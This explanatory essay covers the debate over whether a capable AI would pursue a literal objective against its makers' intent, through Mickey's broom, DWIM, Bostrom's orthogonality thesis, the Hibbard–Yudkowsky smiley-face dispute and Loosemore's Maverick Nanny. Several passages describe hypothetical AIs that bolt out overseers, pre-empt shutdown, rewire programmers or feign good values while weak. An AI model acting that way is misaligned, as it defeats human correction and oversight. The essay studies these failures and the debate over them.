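# Would a capable AI take instructions too literally? Analogy, common sense and the gap between understanding a goal and pursuing it

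## What a specification error is and what is in dispute

In artificial intelligence, a specification error is a mismatch between the objective people give a machine and what they wanted from it. Some researchers worry that such errors in very capable machines could lead to catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, gave a much-quoted example in a New York Times essay (Russell, 2019). He imagined a superintelligent climate controller with the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The controller concludes that it should do this by reducing the human population to zero.

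People often react with disbelief. A machine able to remove eight billion people over their objections must understand a great deal about the world, including people, so they doubt it could miss that nobody who asked for less carbon dioxide wanted humanity removed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, replying to Russell in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, argued that general intelligence cannot exist without the common sense that would temper such a plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had similarly complained that no program could be clever enough to subvert society for goals that people set it, yet not understand the trouble it was causing them.

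In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell quotes Brooks and concedes that the machine may well be aware of the trouble. But he argues that if the objective leaves out the things people stand to lose, this awareness changes nothing, and the problems are "none of its concern". His reply assumes a machine with a fixed objective and no other source of motivation, and much of the later argument is about whether a highly intelligent machine would be like that.

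### Terms

The *objective* is what a system's makers build or train it to bring about or score well on, as they wrote it down or measure it. The *intent* is what the person who set the objective or gave the instruction wanted. In Russell's story, the objective is a concentration of a gas, but the intent includes that people survive, which nobody thought to mention. A specification error shows up when a system satisfies the objective but violates the intent.

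Small specification errors are easy to find. Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes a programmer who wanted a Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. The programmer connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba started driving backwards, because the objective did not count collisions at the back.

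*Competence* is the ability to predict events and choose effective actions, whatever the goal. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces this notion of intelligence back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Russell calls the engineering approach that grew out of it the "standard model": people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Under this approach, greater competence makes a specification error more dangerous. A weak climate controller with the wrong objective wastes electricity, but a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields, would succeed in carrying out that objective.

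A system has *goal robustness* if it keeps pursuing the intended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. A system can lack it even when the written objective is faultless, because training may instil a different goal that happened to correlate with the right one. Nate Soares offered human evolution as a precedent in a 2017 talk, published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he then headed, which studies how to point advanced AI at the right goals. Natural selection optimised brains for passing on genes, but it produced creatures who value love, good food and beauty for their own sake, and who use birth control.

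Soares also points to an asymmetry between failures of competence and failures of goals. If a system's beliefs about the world are wrong, its plans go badly and its score drops, which gives it reason to correct those beliefs. If its goal is wrong, its plans may go very well, and by its own measure there is nothing to correct.

### Mickey Mouse's broom, with numbers

The same talk contains the clearest worked case, which Soares took from an earlier talk by his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Suppose the enchantment is a computer program. Mickey writes an objective that gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the possible results of each action the broom could take and picks an action with a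 high expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

The objective looks modest. There is no bonus for a second bucket, and no way to score more than 1. But the program can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Say that one bucket gives a probability of 0.99 that the cauldron is full, and that endless pouring gives 0.999. The expected scores are then

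- one bucket: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- endless pouring: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

and the program pours for ever, for a gain of 0.009. In ordinary life nobody would flood a room for nine thousandths of anything. The program does it because nothing else appears in the sum.

Mickey cares about more than the cauldron, and Soares sketches a fuller scoring to make the point: minus 10 if the workshop floods, plus 0.2 if the result is funny, minus 1,000,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". Add only the charge for the flood, and suppose that endless pouring is certain to cause one:

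| Plan | Chance of "full" | Score under Mickey's first objective | Score with the flood charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bucket | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Endless pouring | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 − 10 = −9.001 |

Now one bucket easily scores highest. Any penalty above 0.009 would have been enough, so Mickey did not need to get its size exactly right, but he did need to remember to penalize flooding.

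The repair is less secure than it looks. Suppose the broom can dig a drain that cuts the chance of a flood to 0.0005. Pouring then scores 0.999 − 10 × 0.0005 = 0.994, which beats the single bucket again, and off goes the broom with a shovel. If the drain empties into a neighbour's cellar, the new objective has no entry for that. Yudkowsky's version, in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, explains why the gap matters more as machines improve. A robot that could only leave the cauldron empty or fill it would do no harm with the crude objective, since the best available outcome is the same under the crude scoring and under Mickey's. The two come apart once the robot is advanced enough to have further options. (Yudkowsky admits that arguing from a cartoon is a fallacy, and finds the outcome plausible anyway.)

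All of this holds even if the broom's program predicts, with near certainty, that Mickey will be horrified by the flood and never wanted one. That knowledge is part of the program's model of the world, which supplies the probabilities. The score is still 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, so Mickey's horror can affect the choice only by changing the chance that the cauldron ends up full.

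A system that understands what people mean will sometimes do it because that raises its score. Suppose an angry Mickey has an even chance of stopping the broom and tipping the water out if it keeps pouring in plain view. Pouring then scores about 0.5, while stopping after one bucket scores 0.99, so the broom stops. An observer would think it had understood and respected the instruction. But if the broom can bolt the workshop door, pouring behind it scores 0.999 again, and the broom uses what it knows about Mickey's wishes to get round them. Soares makes the general point that information about human concepts may fill a system's world-model without "leaking out" into its objective. Doing what people mean may be useful to such a system for a while, but there is no obvious assurance that it will stay useful as the system finds other ways to raise its score.

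Soares and Russell both conclude that the score itself must depend on what the machine learns about people's wishes. In Russell's proposal, the machine starts out uncertain about the objective and treats human behaviour as evidence of it, which gives it a reason to ask permission and to accept being switched off. Soares stresses that this is difficult, because "do what I mean" is an informal idea and in 2017 nobody knew how to turn it into a precise objective for a machine smarter than its makers.

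### "Do What I Mean"

However, somebody had already turned it into code for one narrow purpose. Around 1970 Warren Teitelman, a programmer at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, added a facility called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", to a version of the programming language Lisp. (Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) dates it to 1968, Teitelman's own later account to 1970.) In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman recalls working one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled the letters. Any competent Lisp programmer looking on would have seen what the commands were supposed to be, even without knowing what the program was for, and Teitelman wondered why the computer should not do the same.

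Before DWIM, an unknown word in a program stopped it with an error. Teitelman had the system call a repair routine first. The routine compared what the user had typed with a list of words that would make sense in the context, allowing for common slips such as doubled or transposed letters. If the best match was close enough, DWIM substituted it, printed a note and carried on. If the match was doubtful, it asked the user. The Interlisp manual's chapter on DWIM, *Automatic Error Correction*, shows a user defining a factorial function with two misspelled names, a 9 and an 8 typed in place of brackets, and one extra bracket. DWIM corrects all five mistakes while the function is running, and the function correctly returns 6 for an input of 3. Users could choose a "trusting" mode, in which DWIM made most corrections without asking, or a "cautious" mode, in which it asked before changing their functions.

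Mitchell used DWIM years later on a Symbolics Lisp Machine, a computer built to run the language, and reports that it worked surprisingly often. She calls it a microcosm of the modern problem. It shows that a machine can infer intent, in a small domain, with very little intelligence. DWIM also acted on what it inferred, because Teitelman had designed it to do so, but its guesses could be wrong. The entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, records that Teitelman once added the feature to the command interpreter at the Xerox PARC laboratory, where the names of backup files ended in a dollar sign. A colleague typed "delete *$" to free some disk space by removing any backups. Since there were none, DWIM changed the command to "delete *", the nearest one that made sense, and began erasing every file on the disk. The colleague stopped it after it had deleted about half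 a dozen files.

DWIM had information about spelling but none about why people delete files. Better knowledge of people would have prevented that accident, but it would not have helped with the broom, because the broom already made excellent predictions about Mickey.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the broom's condition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) "orthogonal", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle accompany "more or less any final goal". One of his deliberately silly examples is an artificial mind that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver.

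Bostrom's thesis depends largely on what he means by "intelligence", which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This is close to what "competence" means here. Some philosophers think that a fully rational agent would grasp moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom does not need to deny this, because an agent might lack whatever faculty that takes and still plan very well, and planning is what makes an agent powerful. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on that view.

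Bostrom also limits the thesis. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The limit that matters most for this dispute is in a footnote, where he explains that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. The thesis therefore defeats the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine *must* come to share its makers' purposes, but it does not show how often the machines engineers actually build will do so. Someone might accept Bostrom's whole paper and still expect that systems trained on human language and human approval will nearly always end up doing what people mean. That expectation needs evidence about training.

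### Four claims in one argument

The reassuring argument is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too sensible to take its orders literally. This argument contains four claims, though it is usually presented as one.

1. Great capability needs broad concepts. A system cannot outmanoeuvre humanity with a handful of specialised tricks.
2. These concepts rest on human-like analogy, that is, on understanding one situation by mapping its relations onto those of another.
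3. A system that has such concepts reads intent. It can tell what the person giving an instruction wanted.
4. A system that reads intent acts on it.

A person may accept some of these claims and reject others. In his answer to Brooks, Russell grants that the machine may understand perfectly well what it is doing to people, but he rejects the fourth claim. Earlier writers on the danger, who often compared such machines to genies that grant the letter of a wish, also relied mainly on rejecting that claim. The second claim is especially Mitchell's. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she counts making analogies among the things that common sense requires. If machines turned out to acquire broad concepts in their own way, one could drop the second claim and keep the rest. The third claim would then be a little weaker, because the machine's concepts might not match people's, and it could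 misinterpret a request where they differ.

The first claim depends on whether competence can be narrow, so that a system is superhuman at strategy but lacks ordinary judgement about what people mean. Game-playing programs have shown this kind of narrow competence for decades. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, but neither program could work out what a person might want from a request. Russell observes that machine abilities vary so much from one kind of task to another that a single scale of intelligence does not apply to them. If so, a machine might well surpass people at planning long before it matched them at understanding what others mean.

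The problem is that the climate example involves people, unlike the board. Russell himself argues that nobody could simply switch the controller off, because it would foresee how humans might interfere and would act first. A machine that can do that has a detailed model of what people believe, fear and are likely to try. It is hard to see how such a model could leave out something as basic as their wish to stay alive. Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that predicting what people will do is a different skill from judging what they meant by an instruction. They can add that a plan that worked physically, before anyone could react, would require less insight into people than one that relied on persuasion.

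The two readings lead to different remedies. If the controller is a narrow strategist, it goes wrong as DWIM did at Xerox PARC, because it doesn't understand what people mean, and a better understanding would help. If its competence is general, it already has that understanding, and the catastrophe can happen only if the fourth claim is false.

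## 2001–2014: The first dispute over machines that are powerful and literal

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. He did not want to control them with laws like the ones Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and need judges to apply them. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

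Hibbard wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard saw a danger in reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because the average would rise if unhappy people died. He wanted the machines to value people as a mother values her children, caring about each one and putting her energy where they need it.

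On a mailing list in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug would satisfy these values, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003) answered that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like that. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that its model would connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and a meaningful job, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said babies start out valuing touch, warmth and milk, and end up loving their mothers. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never thought of "replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

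This answer relies on babies, who have human brains. The two men disagreed about whether a machine that started from a few simple rewards would elaborate them in the same direction as babies do.

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was co-editing. His example now used smiley faces instead of mannequins. Suppose, he wrote, that a neural network trained to tell smiling people from frowning ones puts a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. He asked whether a superintelligence with that network hard-wired into it would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected, and they argued about it by email in June 2006 under the subject line "Re: Two draft papers".

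### How a smile detector comes to accept a drawing

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), works through a small example. Engineers show a learning system some pictures and label each one "smile" or "not a smile". The system has to find a rule that agrees with the labels, and it will later apply that rule to things it has never seen. Here are two rules that it might find:

| Item | Engineers' label | Rule A: a smiling human face | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
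|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A new human smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |
| Two galaxies, two nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |

The engineers want Rule A, but both rules get every training picture right, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other. The rules differ only on objects that did not exist when the engineers chose the pictures.

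Hibbard had said that a superintelligence would not be "fooled" by a drawing. In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that this confused two abilities, discriminating between images and classifying them. Any computer can discriminate between a smiley face and a person, because the two images contain different pixels. But the pixels don't record which images the engineers would count as a smile. A system running Rule B can therefore tell the two apart and still put both in the "smile" class.

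Even a large number of examples may not single out one rule. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white images two pixels wide and two high. A rule assigns yes or no to each image, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If engineers label ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 rules fit every label but differ on the remaining six images.

Yudkowsky does the sum for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. It has 65,536 pixels, which gives 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. A million labelled examples reduce the exponent by a million, leaving

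2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000)

rules that fit all of them. Since 2^65,536 is a number with nearly twenty thousand digits, subracting a million from it makes hardly any difference.

This does not show that a learning system will choose a bad rule, because real systems do not pick at random from all the rules that fit. They favour some rules, usually simpler ones, and could learn nothing without such a preference (an "inductive bias"). But the system's preference may differ from the engineers'. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky says that even after a million training cases, one cannot assume that the simplest boundary around the positive examples will exclude every molecular smiley face. All the photographs come from a world in which nobody can make such things, so the training cases include none.

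Yudkowsky illustrates this failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set, and it then classified all the others correctly. At the Pentagon, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the empty forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. The story may well be false. In a note to a later printing of the chapter, Yudkowsky says he could not find a first-hand report, but adds that failures of this type are nonetheless a real concern for anyone building neural networks.

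Engineers could label drawings as "not a smile", and Hibbard pointed out that even simple networks can learn the difference. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mistake something else for a smile, such as a very realistic sculpture of a face. He also argued that a perfect detector would not help. Suppose the machine's concept covers exactly those facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can wire a face into a permanent smile and start making copies.

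The second answer describes a different fault. The machine that makes drawings has the wrong idea of a smile, while the one that copies faces has the right idea but pursues smiles themselves, which were only a sign of what Hibbard wanted.

### Hibbard's charge of contradiction

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He objected that the smiley-face story assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a drawing from a human face. In an email on 7 June, he demanded to know whether the story was about a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. He thought it worked only by disguising the first as the second.

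The charge does not hold against the 2001 proposal. In that proposal, "relatively simple machines" first learn a recogniser, and a more complex machine later takes the recogniser's output as its values. If the recogniser stays fixed, the planning component can know everything about faces, drawings and the people who built it, and will still choose whatever the old recogniser scores highly. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognisers more accurate than any human. That may be true, but people would measure that accuracy on the faces available to them.

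The charge is stronger against Hibbard's position in 2006, because by then he had given up hard-wiring. On 5 June he quoted a 2004 proposal with two layers of learning. One set of processes keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is people's agreement. Another learns how to act, and its reward is the happiness that the first set recognises. The recogniser now improves along with everything else. On 15 June Hibbard explained why he expected this to turn out well. People depend on agreeing with one another about how to classify things, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them.

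Hibbard's argument depends on that "if". He now argues that intelligence brings the right classifications when combined with the right reward, rather than by itself, and Yudkowsky had already asked what the reward would pick out. Tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. The design is also somewhat circular, because the agreement comes from what Hibbard calls "the currently recognized set of humans". If the machine's notion of a human drifts, the things it wrongly recognises as human help decide whether that notion is right. People's judgements could correct the notion while it is still close, but a machine that can manufacture things it recognises as human, and that agree with it, is under no such pressure.

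Yudkowsky explained on 6 June why he did not expect people to correct the machine in time. He wrote that the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces when it is young, so nobody has the chance to tell it that those faces are wrong, and that by the time it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers count for very little against a galaxy of smiles.

Hibbard had a fair complaint. He had asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of his proposal, in which the machine recognises people's emotions as accurately as any human, gives every death the worst possible score, weights unhappiness above happiness and learns what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky called these changes "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and declined to discuss them. They would have removed the smiley faces, and Yudkowsky did not explain what would go wrong instead.

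A comment below *Magical Categories* gets closer to the truth than either man did in 2006. Another commenter attributes it to Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg argues that a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions, because intelligence requires that ability. Such a machine could still try to turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but it would not do so because it mistook a smiling face for a happy person. Hibbard was right to find that mistake implausible in a superintelligence, but the catastrophe could happen without it.

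### Wishes and ghosts

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky poses the problem using an imaginary machine with no mind, the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set odds. For example, if the pump resets 99% of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

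Your elderly mother is in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot go in. The pump does not take instructions in English, so you hold up her photograph for its scanner to match to her body, and you make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre of the building. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and avoids futures in which you press it, but a burning beam crushes you before you can.

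If you then forbid explosions, she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You could forbid that too, but you also care whether she is burned, whether the rescue terrifies her, and (somewhat less) whether the family dog survives. Each of these matters only in some futures, and you cannot tell in advance which future the pump will produce. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

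The pump has no beliefs about what you want, so the story cannot show that a clever machine would misunderstand you. In May 2024, when Yudkowsky and his critics were quarrelling over what his early writings had predicted, he added a note saying that the essay is about how much has to be put into a machine's goals and makes no claim about what a superintelligence could understand. The pump's lack of beliefs is also why the story, on its own, does not refute Hibbard, since a rescuer with a mind would know about gas mains, dogs and mothers without anyone listing them. The story does show that somebody or something has to supply that judgement, because the wish leaves nearly all of it out.

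*Ghosts in the Machine*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, tries to explain why people tend to assume that a machine will work out what its programmer meant. He borrows an anecdote about a beginner whose program was supposed to multiply prices by quantities and print the totals. It printed zeroes because the instructions to print came before the instructions to multiply. The student protested that the right solution was logical, so the computer should put the instructions in the right order. Yudkowsky thinks people imagine AI in the same way, as though a little ghost inside the machine reads the program, sees what the programmer meant and does that. But the program is the AI itself, with no ghost inside to interpret it, so any charitable reading has to come from something in the program.

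A commenter points out that the student had only chosen the wrong language, since in some programming languages the computer does work out the order for itself. Teitelman's DWIM, which repaired misspelled commands, was also designed to interpret instructions charitably. Yudkowsky could accept both examples. In 2011 he suggested that an AI might check its code against what its programmers had intended, but he worried that the programmers might get this check wrong as well. If the AI's objective includes maximising their satisfaction with the code, rewiring their brains may satisfy them more than any improvement to the code could.

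### Loosemore's Maverick Nanny

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014), who taught at Wells College in New York State, calls this whole class of scenarios "logically incoherent". He names the AIs in them. The Gobbling Psychopath comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that goal-driven systems will resist being switched off and grab resources unless their designers take special precautions. The Smiley Tiling Berserker comes from Yudkowsky. The Maverick Nanny is told to make people happy and puts all of humanity on a drip. Loosemore found this scenario in a *New Yorker* article by the psychologist Gary Marcus and in a Q&A by MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser. In Muehlhauser's version, the humans sit contentedly in jars.

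Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains. He asks why a machine that proposed the same thing could still be considered superintelligent.

He thinks the answer lies in an unspoken assumption that the AI has a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. The broom that flooded Mickey's workshop is an example of this design. Such a system represents knowledge as symbols with clear meanings, combines them into propositions, gives each proposition a degree of truth and derives new propositions from old ones. Its goals are also propositions. A planning mechanism breaks each goal into subgoals, and a formula scores possible states of the world so that the system can seek the highest expected score.

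Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", which is closer to a neural network. It has many small elements, most of which represent nothing in particular. Each has its own internal machinery and adjusts its state to fit the others as well as it can. The links between them are *weak constraints*, meaning that each pushes towards some result but none can dictate it. A reader does something similar with a smudged word. The legible letters, the length of the gap, the grammar and the sense of the sentence all favour some words over others, and the reader settles on the word that fits most of them. Loosemore expects a swarm system's motives to work in the same way as its thoughts. The goal "make people happy" would be tied to everything the system knew about happiness, including the fact that people like to be consulted, rather than being a single line that could go wrong on its own.

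He then compares the number of working examples of each type. Nobody has ever built a Canonical Logical AI with general intelligence, but he counts humans as swarm relaxation intelligences, so there are "approximately seven billion" of those.

Loosemore's main argument is against an assumption he attributes to the doomsday writers and calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. According to this doctrine, a logical AI may be unsure of many things, but once it has reached a conclusion it will never treat that conclusion as a possible malfunction. Loosemore argues that any intelligent machine would know that it is fallible. It would know that some of its abstract symbols have no clear reference, that new information can overturn old beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, that it sometimes has to cut a search short, and that changes to its reasoning machinery can have unexpected effects.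 Under the doctrine, it would still act as if it were infallible. If the programmers explained to the Nanny that her plan was obviously the product of a design error, the scenario would work only if she replied "I don't care". Loosemore does not believe that a coherent intelligence could tolerate such a contradiction.

From this he predicts that anyone who did manage to build a logical AI would end up with a safe one. The machine would notice the contradiction in its design and look for a better design that took as much context into account as possible. It would turn itself into a swarm relaxation system and put the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions in the most secure place it could.

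In a longer version that he posted online, Loosemore explains how this might happen. The engineers would have the half-finished machine help redesign itself. Long before it had access to any dopamine, it would tell them that its reasoning was unstable and recommend the change. He stresses that it would do this because it predicted more instability if nobody fixed the problem, not out of concern for human values.

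### A contradiction or only a bad design?

Loosemore's list of things the machine knows about itself is convincing, but every item concerns beliefs and reasoning, which give the machine grounds to doubt that its plan will work. The Nanny might well doubt that dopamine produces the brain state its formula scores, and should test this. The programmers, however, agree that the plan will score highly and object to the formula itself. The Nanny can answer "I don't care" without claiming to be infallible. It may accept everything they say, including that they wanted something else and made a mistake when they wrote the formula, and still conclude without contradiction that the plan scores highest.

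So for a machine that computes a formula, Loosemore has shown that the design is terrible, but not that it is incoherent. The self-repair does not follow either. For the reason Soares gave, a machine has a motive to correct its faulty reasoning but none to replace its formula. After the repair, it would pursue the same objective with better judgement about how to achieve it.

But suppose the objective is a sentence, and the machine uses its general understanding to work out what the sentence requires. It would then interpret "make people happy" according to its best understanding of happiness, and the fact that everyone on Earth is screaming at the Nanny to stop would be strong evidence that she has it wrong. For a machine like that, ignoring the protests would be a failure of reasoning. Loosemore's opponents often wrote as if they had this machine in mind, so he could reasonably ask why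 something so intelligent would follow instructions so badly. Muehlhauser's example is an AI "programmed to maximize human happiness", which sounds like an instruction that an intelligent reader has misunderstood. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, even calls its imaginary superintelligence a Golem Genie, a "precise, instruction-following genie" that recognises only exact specifications.

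Loosemore also makes a fair point about checking. Yudkowsky's machine rewires its programmers to get their approval, and Loosemore asks why it did not consult them about the rewiring if it is supposed to consult them before acting. Yudkowsky had described a machine that maximises its programmers' satisfaction, which gives it a reason to tamper with them. Loosemore has in mind a machine that must ask before it acts, a requirement that gives it no such reason. He says it would be trivial to rank this rule above efficiency. The ranking may be easy, but it is harder to define what counts as an action, or as an honest question that does not steer the answer, and a system seeking a high score would tend to exploit any loose definition.

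Loosemore argued in discussions of the paper that a disaster would need thousands of the swarm's constraints to fail independently at the same moment. Some invented numbers show why independence matters. Suppose each constraint has a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way, and the majority decides. If the constraints fail independently, the system errs 10% of the time with one constraint, about 2.8% with three and about 0.03% with eleven. With thousands, the risk practically vanishes. If instead they all come from the same flawed training and go wrong together, the risk is 10% no matter how many there are. Loosemore's design would resist isolated mistakes, but he had no argument that its makers' mistakes would be isolated. Critics also objected that people disagree about ethics far more than about what is in a picture, so a swarm might settle firmly on an answer that many people would hate.

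### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Loosemore had made the core of his case before 2014, in an essay against what he called "dumb superintelligence". In September 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, published a well-known answer to this way of thinking, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

Bensinger argues that a superintelligence could understand a wish and still have no interest in what the wisher meant by it. He illustrates this with a parody of a safety proof that overlooks the possibility. In the parody, he asks a superintelligence to fulfill his values and finds himself standing in a heap of ashes. He then concludes that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to grant the wish, and it can't hate him because nobody built it to.

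The rest of the essay considers an obvious remedy, which is to tell the machine "do what I mean" and let its intelligence fill in the details. Bensinger's main objection is that programmers have to install this goal before the superintelligence exists. They build a *seed*, a more modest program that is good at improving programs, and the seed rewrites itself until it becomes superintelligent. The finished superintelligence would understand "do what I mean" better than the programmers do, but the seed may not understand it at all, and the programmers cannot ask the superintelligence to help them write the seed's code.

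An instruction to adopt better values once the seed is clever enough to know what those are also has to be written as code. The programmers have to write a criterion for "better" before they fully understand it themselves. If the criterion is slightly off, the machine will improve itself towards the wrong thing, and by the time it understands what they wanted, it will have no reason to go back.

Bensinger also explains why he expects machines to become skilled before they have good values. Far more people work on skill. More intelligence helps with nearly any goal, so even a badly designed system will tend to preserve and increase its own. Machines also get constant feedback on their predictions, because bad ones fail, but nothing comparable shows them when their answers to ethical questions are wrong. He thinks partial success is less useful in ethics as well. A slightly better programmer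 can build an even better one, whereas a machine with half of human values is as likely to get worse as to improve.

Loosemore replied that he had never argued that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" must be too dumb to be dangerous. He was objecting to people who imagine an AI that is wildly incoherent in one domain, such as human happiness, and flawlessly brilliant in every other. To defeat humanity, he argued, the machine would have to grasp countless subtleties about what people think and how they might try to shut it down. He thought his opponents had to explain why it would understand all that but not whether people enjoy being put on a drip. In the longer version of his paper, he adds that a machine prone to such lapses would have had them throughout its development and would never have become superintelligent.

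If the drip is a lapse in reasoning, this is a strong argument, since reasoning faults tend to affect many tasks. But a fault in the objective need not affect anything else. Suppose a first-rate chess program's scoring is reversed, so that it tries to get checkmated. Its play will look idiotic to anyone who assumes it is trying to win, but it will understand chess as well as it did before. It will sacrifice its pieces ingeniously and see further ahead than any human trying to stop it.

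Another side of the childhood argument is that even if a bad objective does not hold a machine back, its makers might notice it early enough to correct it. Yudkowsky replies that a young smile-maximiser has to please people to get its smiles, so it behaves as a benevolent machine would. One commenter on *Magical Categories* goes further, arguing that once such a machine understood its position, it would gain far more from tricking the programmers than from their smiles, and might tell them that it had grasped the morality they were trying to teach. This makes the danger harder to detect and the theory harder to test, because good behaviour by a weak machine fits both accounts.

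### Perverse instantiation and contraception

Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name *perverse instantiation*. He meant that a machine does what its makers asked, but in a way that they did not foresee and would hate (an online reading group summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 12*). For example, a machine asked to make people smile might interfere with their facial muscles or brain chemistry. Bostrom argues that a machine that clever would know what we meant, but its goal would be to make us smile, not to do what we meant. A modest request offers little protection. A machine whose goal is exactly ten paperclips can always use more resources to become surer that it has ten, just as Mickey's broom could never be certain that the cauldron was full.

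One member of the reading group thought this was easy to fix. The member proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The member argued that any perverse way of doing this would break the instruction, and that there was no reason to suppose a machine could understand "make ten paperclips" if it couldn't understand "without disturbing the world".

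This seems right for a machine that reads English and is motivated to comply, and it is a good argument against stories in which such a machine goes wrong because of a badly worded request. The member recognised that a real objective might not be in English, but thought that anyone who could specify the paperclips could specify the rest. That is much less clear. A camera can count ten paperclips, but to specify "as usual", somebody has to say how the whole world would have gone without the machine and which departures from that matter.

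MIRI's writers support the claim that knowing is not caring with Soares's example of birth control, which he took from evolution. People have long understood that sex is pleasant because it leads to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they are making a mistake. Learning what sex is "for" taught them about their origins but didn't make them want to have as many children as possible.

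The comparison is particularly awkward for Loosemore because he uses the human race as his proof that swarm relaxation works. These seven billion swarm systems can work out what process shaped them, yet they feel no duty to carry out its "purpose". Most people are decent, but not because such minds have a general tendency to adopt the aims of the process that produced them.

The contraception example is weaker as a forecast about machines. Natural selection has no intentions for people to defy. It could not foresee developments such as contraception, explain itself to early humans, or reward them for grasping the idea of genetic fitness and acting on it. Engineers can do all of this while a system is still learning. The example proves that a mind can understand the purpose behind its design without caring about it, but not how often that will happen when the designers are watching and have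 a concept they want the mind to care about.

### Does the genie need a hand-written objective?

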